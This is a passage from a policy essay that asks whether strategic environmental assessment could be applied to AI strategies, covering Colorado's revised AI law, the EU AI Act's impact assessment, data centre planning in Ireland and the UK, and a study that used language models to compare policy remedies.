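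Ball predicts that firms would respond by centralising their decisions about AI, discouraging staff from experimenting and monitoring their computers, which would slow the spread of a useful technology. Ball would exempt general-purpose models completely, and would define discrimination by intent rather than unequal outcomes. Ball also complains that assessors often judge an algorithm without comparing it with the human decisions it would replace. SEA is less open to this complaint because it starts from a baseline.

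The example of the dentist is not entirely convincing. A reader commented on the article that changing a business so much without understanding the system would be irresponsible, whatever the law required. The Colorado act also exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing an assessment, but not those that trained the system on their own data, as this dentist arguably did. But Ball is right that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A ministry that gave one to all its officials would have the same difficulty.

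Several American states have since moved in Ball's direction. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to fears of overregulation, which were reflected in the federal campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay.

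Colorado's new law drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, a change the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects to in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Companies must still tell people about important automated decisions and, in some cases, let them correct false data or ask for a human review. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 act in March 2025, and Texas passed a law that year aimed at intentional discrimination, much as Ball had recommended.

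California has kept more of the older approach. Its privacy regulations require many businesses to carry out a risk assessment before using automated tools for significant decisions. California's other rules on these tools take effect on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

European critics make similar complaints. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls this year's amendments "more cosmetic than real".

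### Companies that assess themselves

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, is more sympathetic to impact assessment but doubts that companies will do it well. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that impact assessment is most useful when nobody knows a project's effects, the developers are best placed to find out but have little incentive to, and the public cannot get the information any other way. AI fits this description. But because outsiders know so little, regulators have to rely on the company, which has considerable freedom in how it carries out the assessment.

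Selbst expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to influence how companies use this freedom. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might avoid testing for bias if a rejected applicant could later use the results in court. Independent assessors would only partly help, because they would depend on the industry for income and want a reputation for being easy to work with.

Selbst still sees value in these assessments. They may do little at first to make companies consider harm early, but even incomplete records could help lawmakers write better rules later, and the habit of keeping them could gradually change how the industry works. The argument concerns private companies, and Selbst says public bodies need a separate analysis. But public bodies can avoid assessments too. Selbst cites a newspaper report that Canada's defence department had skirted the federal rules on AI.

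### Whether tiering would help

A supporter of SEA could reply that a public body should assess the plan first and use tiering to reduce the work left for later assessments.

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to give its staff a general-purpose AI assistant. When it assesses the plan, the ministry could sort the possible uses into groups. Officials could summarise documents without further assessment, but would need one before using the assistant to help decide who receives benefits. The ministry might rule out using it to impose penalties. An official with a new idea would then check which group it belonged to, and usually would not have to write anything. This would reduce the delay that worries Ball. It would also partly answer Selbst, because the ministry would choose which harms to investigate and could use its own records of claims and appeals.

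Experience with environmental assessment gives this reply some support. In 2012 the US Interior Department completed a single assessment of solar energy development on public land in six south-western states. In 2015 it approved three projects in one of the resulting zones and reported that their reviews had taken less than ten months, under half the time of project-by-project reviews. But solar farms resemble one another much more than the uses of an AI assistant do, and a supplier may update its model soon after the ministry finishes its assessment.

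Tiering would also not help the dentist, who is not carrying out a government plan. The welfare ministry would still depend on the supplier for information about the model's training and known faults, although it could refuse to buy from a company that withheld that information. And the ministry would be assessing a programme it wanted to go ahead, so it might play down the harm as a company would.

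### Regulatory impact assessment

Governments already study proposed laws through regulatory impact assessments, in which officials define a problem, compare several ways to deal with it (usually including doing nothing), and estimate the costs and benefits of each. If this works well enough for AI, a separate policy-level assessment may be unnecessary.

The European Commission published such an assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Apart from leaving the law unchanged, it compared five options:

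- a voluntary labelling scheme
- separate rules for particular sectors
- mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only
- the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- mandatory requirements for all AI systems

The Commission chose the fourth. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these costs come to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

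The Commission also considered the effects on fundamental rights and received 1,215 responses to a public consultation. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version in December 2020 and approved a revised one the following March. In this respect the process was stricter than SEA usually is.

SEA would clearly add consultation on the assessment itself. The Commission's 2020 consultation was about an earlier policy paper, and the public could read the finished assessment only after the Commission had adopted its proposal. A procedure modelled on the SEA Directive would have let people comment on the assessment earlier, alongside a draft of the proposal.

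The duty to give reasons would add less, because the Commission already explains its choices in a memorandum attached to each proposal. SEA would also require a statement after the final decision explaining how the authority had dealt with people's comments. Monitoring would be only partly new. The AI Act already requires the Commission to evaluate the law periodically, and SEA would extend this to the effects of individual plans.

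Neither procedure handles late changes well. The Commission's 2021 assessment covered neither the chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and the Council added after the assessment was published, nor what became Article 27, which Parliament successfully pressed for. The SEA Directive would not have solved this, because it requires the assessment before a plan goes to the legislature and does not make legislators repeat it when they amend the text.

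A legal duty would at least be harder to avoid. The Commission carries out impact assessments largely under its own guidelines and an agreement with the other EU institutions, and it can decide that a proposal does not need one. When it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI in November 2025, it published a shorter staff paper instead of a full impact assessment.

A regulatory assessment can also be very narrow. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks Colorado to publish one for the rules under its new law, with a "quantitative analysis" of the costs to businesses. A study limited to those costs would not estimate how many people automated systems wrongly refuse a loan or a job. Regulatory assessments also normally begin with a proposed law or rule,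 so a strategy that only funds AI or encourages agencies to buy it may never receive one. SEA would only partly fill this gap if lawmakers copied the Directive's exemption for budgets.

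## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

A duty modelled on SEA might cover the AI strategies that regulatory assessments miss, depending partly on how governments write those strategies, whether officials can predict the effects and would act on the findings, and whether a national procedure suits a global technology. Recent plans for data centres provide some evidence on these points, but there is much less for AI software.

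### Finding a plan to assess

The SEA Directive's tests for plans and programmes would exclude most decisions about AI.

| Decision | Does a public authority prepare it? | Does a law require or regulate it? | Does it set conditions for permitting building projects? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Yes | Usually not | No | Outside |
| Programme of AI systems for public agencies | Yes | Sometimes | No | Outside |
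| Company's decision to train a model | No | No | No | Outside |
| Statutory land-use plan with sites for data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |

The hypothetical programme of twelve fraud-screening systems would fall outside strategic environmental assessment even if a statute required the ministry to buy them, because installing software doesn't need development consent. A private laboratory training a model would also fall outside, because it is not a public authority. It may need an EIA for the data centre it uses, but the EIA would cover matters such as noise, water and power, not what people later do with the model.

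If lawmakers copied the Directive word for word, they would leave out nearly everything that Christofi and the impact assessment specialists want governments to assess. They would need a different trigger for assessment, perhaps a commitment to spend more than a certain sum on AI or to use it in decisions about more than a certain number of people. They would also have to decide what to do about documents that no law requires.

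Ireland's policy on data centres illustrates the problem. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The government published a statement on their role in the economy in 2018 and revised it in July 2022. Neither version went through SEA screening, according to a ministerial answer published by the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament. No law required the statements, and the minister said they concerned how policies interact rather than development or planning directly. The minister added that the planning system, energy regulation and the assessments of statutory development plans dealt with the environmental effects.

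But the 2022 statement does influence which data centres Ireland gets. In it, the government prefers data centres that use the grid efficiently and can be located beside renewable generation or storage. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Large Energy User Action Plan*, published in January 2026, confirms that new data centres must still follow these principles. The plan would also steer some of the largest energy users, at sites of hundreds of megawatts, towards "green energy parks", mostly after 2030.

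None of the plan's 17 actions is an SEA, although some resemble parts of one. Officials are to model several scenarios for where large users might locate and how much power they would need. The department is also studying the economic effects of data centres and how the sector might develop after 2030. Both exercises start from the aim of attracting investment, so an option with fewer data centres may get little attention. The Irish Times' *New plan for large energy users envisages almost €19bn investment* (2026) reports a warning from Friends of the Earth that the plan could favour the industry over households, existing businesses and Ireland's climate obligations. A separate National Planning Statement on the parks, also due in 2026, is a better candidate for SEA because it will guide planning decisions.

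In England the best candidate is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Ministers would use it to decide applications from developers who opt into the national planning system for major infrastructure. The Planning Act 2008 requires an appraisal of sustainability before ministers can adopt such a statement. These appraisals normally also serve as SEAs, and the UK Government has published them with its energy policy statements.

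It is too early to say whether an appraisal will change the data centre policy. The public consultation runs until 8 January 2027, and a committee of MPs did not call for evidence until 4 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence*, 2026).

The government has already made several of the larger choices. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports the government's estimate that the UK will need about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, three times what it has now. The government has designated five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres will get faster grid connections and cheaper power. English planning authorities must also give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. If the appraisal takes that need as given, it will only compare ways of meeting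 it, and will come too late, as many project assessments do.

Scotland has so far acted mainly on individual projects. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) requires an EIA for every new data centre above 50 megawatts. The coalition Stop Climate Chaos Scotland welcomed this in a letter to the minister, *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), but also asked for a national consultation on what purposes such data centres would serve and who should pay for the extra grid capacity, and for an independent analysis of their effect on the grid and on Scotland's route to net zero. An SEA could cover most of what the coalition asked for.

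The UK, Ireland and the EU appear not to have published an SEA of any AI strategy. The Directive is addressed to member states, so it does not oblige the Commission to assess its own AI plans. A government could find out whether such an assessment is practical by trying one voluntarily. If officials could not work out which activities the strategy would bring about, they would learn that they needed to assess the spending programmes under it instead.

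### Predicting and measuring the effects

Smuha concedes that societal harm is less tangible than pollution. A scientist can take samples from a river above and below a factory, but has no comparable way to measure harm to the rule of law. Some effects can still be counted, such as how often officials overturn an AI recommendation. If an official never overturns one, the official may be relying on the system too much or the system may be very accurate, and someone would have to examine a sample of cases to find out which.

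Even physical effects can be difficult to predict when a technology changes how much people consume. Suppose, with invented figures, that autonomous vehicles use 20% less energy per kilometre. If people then travel 20% further, total energy use falls by 4% (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). If they travel 30% further, it rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A fairly small error in the travel forecast therefore turns a benefit into a harm. Bond and Dusík say that many corporate studies of new technologies nevertheless assume the best case.

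An assessment can also become outdated as technology changes. Scotland's national planning framework describes the effect of "green data centres" on the country's emissions targets as negligible overall. But the countryside charity APRS found that the framework's greenhouse gas assessment left out hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that technology companies now want to build, according to Newswav's *Government slammed for ‘shocking’ failure on hyperscale data centre emissions*. The government published the assessment in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and could hardly have foreseen the boom that followed. The lesson for SEA is mostly about monitoring, since a duty to check the assessment's main assumptions every year would have exposed the gap fairly soon.

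Researchers have begun looking for quicker ways to compare AI policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested one on three possible harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their method covers two stages of an SEA, comparing alternatives and taking account of public opinion, although they did not intend to conduct one.

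The four researchers started with short stories, three for each harm, that a language model had written about the United States roughly five years in the future. In an earlier study, members of the public had read the stories and suggested remedies, such as having news publishers disclose any use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation could be combined in just over two billion ways. Other participants had rated how much they agreed with each remedy and how urgent it was. Acting as the expert panel, the researchers scored each remedy's cost and excluded any that even one of them considered illegal or technically impossible, which left 22 for political manipulation.

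To test a combination, a language model rewrote each story as if those remedies were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated the old and new versions on five-point scales for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The researchers combined the results in a formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the average fall in the harm ratings, with severity weighted at 65% and the number of people affected at 35%. C is the total cost of the remedies, and D is their average public rating. All three are on a common scale, and the weights α, β and γ set how much each one counts.

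Since nobody could test two billion combinations, they used a genetic algorithm. It scores a random set of combinations, mixes the better ones into new ones with occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. The result is a good combination but not necessarily the best one.

| What counted in the score | Average number of remedies chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in people affected |
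|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

Three remedies reduced severity by about 95% as much as eleven did, which would be useful for a government with a limited budget. When the researchers ignored cost, the combinations from two thirds of the runs included at least one remedy the panel had ruled out. The results also varied a good deal between runs, and two thirds of the final combinations appeared only once.

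Barnett and colleagues describe these figures as measuring perceived harm, not actual harm, so they are not forecasts. With equal weights, for example, the method often chose a single remedy for political manipulation, a rule that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. A language model asked to imagine this rule in force may write a story in which it works, but real companies might comply badly or not at all.

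The ratings are uncertain too. The model's ratings of 18 stories correlated with those of 109 Americans at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. But in a larger set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, the raters hardly agreed, with an average reliability of 0.07. The model may therefore reproduce an average opinion that few people hold. Claude models gave lower ratings than o3-mini, although the falls in harm did not differ significantly between them.

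Each run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. A ministry could afford this at the start of an assessment, to find combinations of remedies that officials had not considered. It would still need evidence from pilots or from other countries before relying on any of them. So far only the researchers have tried the method. To learn whether anyone can predict the effects of an AI programme, a government would have to publish its predictions before the launch and have someone independent compare them with the results a few years later.

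### Whether SEA changes decisions

Better predictions would matter little if authorities ignored them. The European Commission evaluated the SEA Directive in 2019 and concluded that the directive had helped authorities integrate environmental concerns into their plans, although its influence varied between countries. The benefits were hard to quantify, and much of the evidence came from the opinions of people who work with SEA.

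Such an evaluation cannot easily establish what would have happened without assessment, because the Directive made it compulsory for most of the plans researchers would want to compare. A change between the draft and the final plan does not prove that the assessment had an effect, since the authority might have made the same change after an ordinary consultation. Researchers could learn more by comparing small local plans close to the screening threshold, where some authorities require an SEA and others do not. If the assessed plans changed no more than the others, the procedure probably has little effect.

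In *Making SEA Great Again with Artificial Intelligence* (Nooteboom, 2025), a theoretical paper that draws on practical experience, the Dutch researcher Sibout Nooteboom argues that the SEA Protocol relies on the public to hold authorities to account before they adopt a plan. The procedure makes the conflicts between a government's policies visible, but in his view this works only where public opinion influences the powerful interests behind the plan.

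Public opinion seems to influence plans for data centres. Clark and colleagues report that the UK government published a "Data Centre Covenant" in October 2026 amid growing local opposition. Developers who volunteer to meet its tests on community benefits and environmental standards can get a grid connection sooner. The government noticed the opposition without an SEA, because people can see a data centre and object to it. People are much less likely to notice twelve fraud-screening systems, so they would learn more from a published assessment of those. But the claimants most affected may have less influence over ministers than homeowners near a building site.

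Nooteboom also thinks that authorities cooperate more when they choose to carry out an SEA than when the law forces them to. A weaker ministry may be able to persuade a stronger one to join a voluntary assessment whose published steps create public expectations, and he cites Senegal as an example. This conflicts with Bond and Dusík's call for courts to enforce more than procedure. But authorities that volunteer were probably more willing to cooperate in the first place, so their success does not show that a legal duty would work worse. Voluntary assessment also doesn't help with a ministry that would rather not look for harm. A government could reasonably start with a few voluntary assessments, but it would need a legal duty for the programmes that ministries least want to examine.

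The environmental procedure is changing while others consider copying it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed time limits for assessments, citing geopolitical and competitive pressures. McCann FitzGerald's *The EU's proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* explains that a common set of faster rules would apply in every sector, not only in strategic ones such as data centres. Authorities could extend the time limits in exceptional cases, and people would keep their right to go to court, according to Chambers and Partners' *Commission proposal for a regulation to speed up environmental assessments*. Each member state would also have to set up contact points to coordinate assessments, and the European Parliament's summary specifies that these contact points should have enough staff.

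Opponents think the measures would do too much harm. ClientEarth's *Reckless Risk-taking*, an analysis by a group of environmental lawyers, calls some of them unnecessary or irrelevant to the proposal's stated aims and predicts that they will cause avoidable but irreversible harm. Deadlines would probably do less damage where assessors know the subject well. Ecologists assessing a wind plan can use decades of bird counts, while officials assessing an AI programme might have to spend months finding out which systems the agencies already use.

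The UK may go further than shortening the process, because the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 lets ministers replace both SEA and EIA with "environmental outcomes reports", which would judge plans and projects against outcomes the government had specified. Something similar could suit AI, because Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown already recommend testing policies against objectives. It would also give ministers more control over the result. If they specified lower administrative costs and fewer fraudulent claims as the outcomes for a welfare programme, an assessor would have no obvious place to report that the programme had led to repeated investigations of honest claimants.

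### National assessments and global effects

Bond and Dusík have doubts about assessing global trends because so many decisions, in many countries, produce them. They say that some form of international assessment is necessary, but that nationalism makes it particularly difficult to achieve. Nooteboom similarly concludes that changing a whole society takes countless decisions by public and private bodies, and that no single SEA can cover them all.

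How much a national assessment misses depends on the effect being assessed. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but 22% of Ireland's metered electricity. The Irish government can therefore learn a lot about its own grid from a national assessment. It would learn much less about the climate, because a company refused permission in Ireland might build in a country with dirtier electricity. Global emissions could then rise, while an assessment confined to Ireland would show an improvement.

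The SEA Protocol provides a partial answer. Like the Directive, it entitles other member countries to the documents and to consultations if a plan is likely to affect them significantly. A country that expects such effects can also request notification under Article 10. These rights suit harm that crosses a particular border. If one country planned a cluster of data centres that would draw heavily on a neighbour's electricity or a shared river, the neighbour could explain the likely effects and propose another site.

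The procedure is less suited to AI services, which may slightly affect dozens of countries at once. A government that planned to automate its customer service might eliminate jobs in call centres abroad. Only countries that have joined the Protocol can ask for consultations, and its rules do not cover employment. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI developers are based, has joined. The duty to consult also applies only to plans and programmes, so a country could adopt a national AI policy with large effects abroad without consulting anyone.

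Governments could extend the idea without waiting for a global treaty. Several ministries from different countries could assess a joint purchase of AI systems, or agree on what to measure so that they could add up their results. Nooteboom recommends voluntary partnerships of this kind between authorities whose decisions depend on one another. Joint assessments would not measure a worldwide change in employment, but they could show that ten countries were about to rely on the same supplier, which no country would discover by assessing only its own plans.
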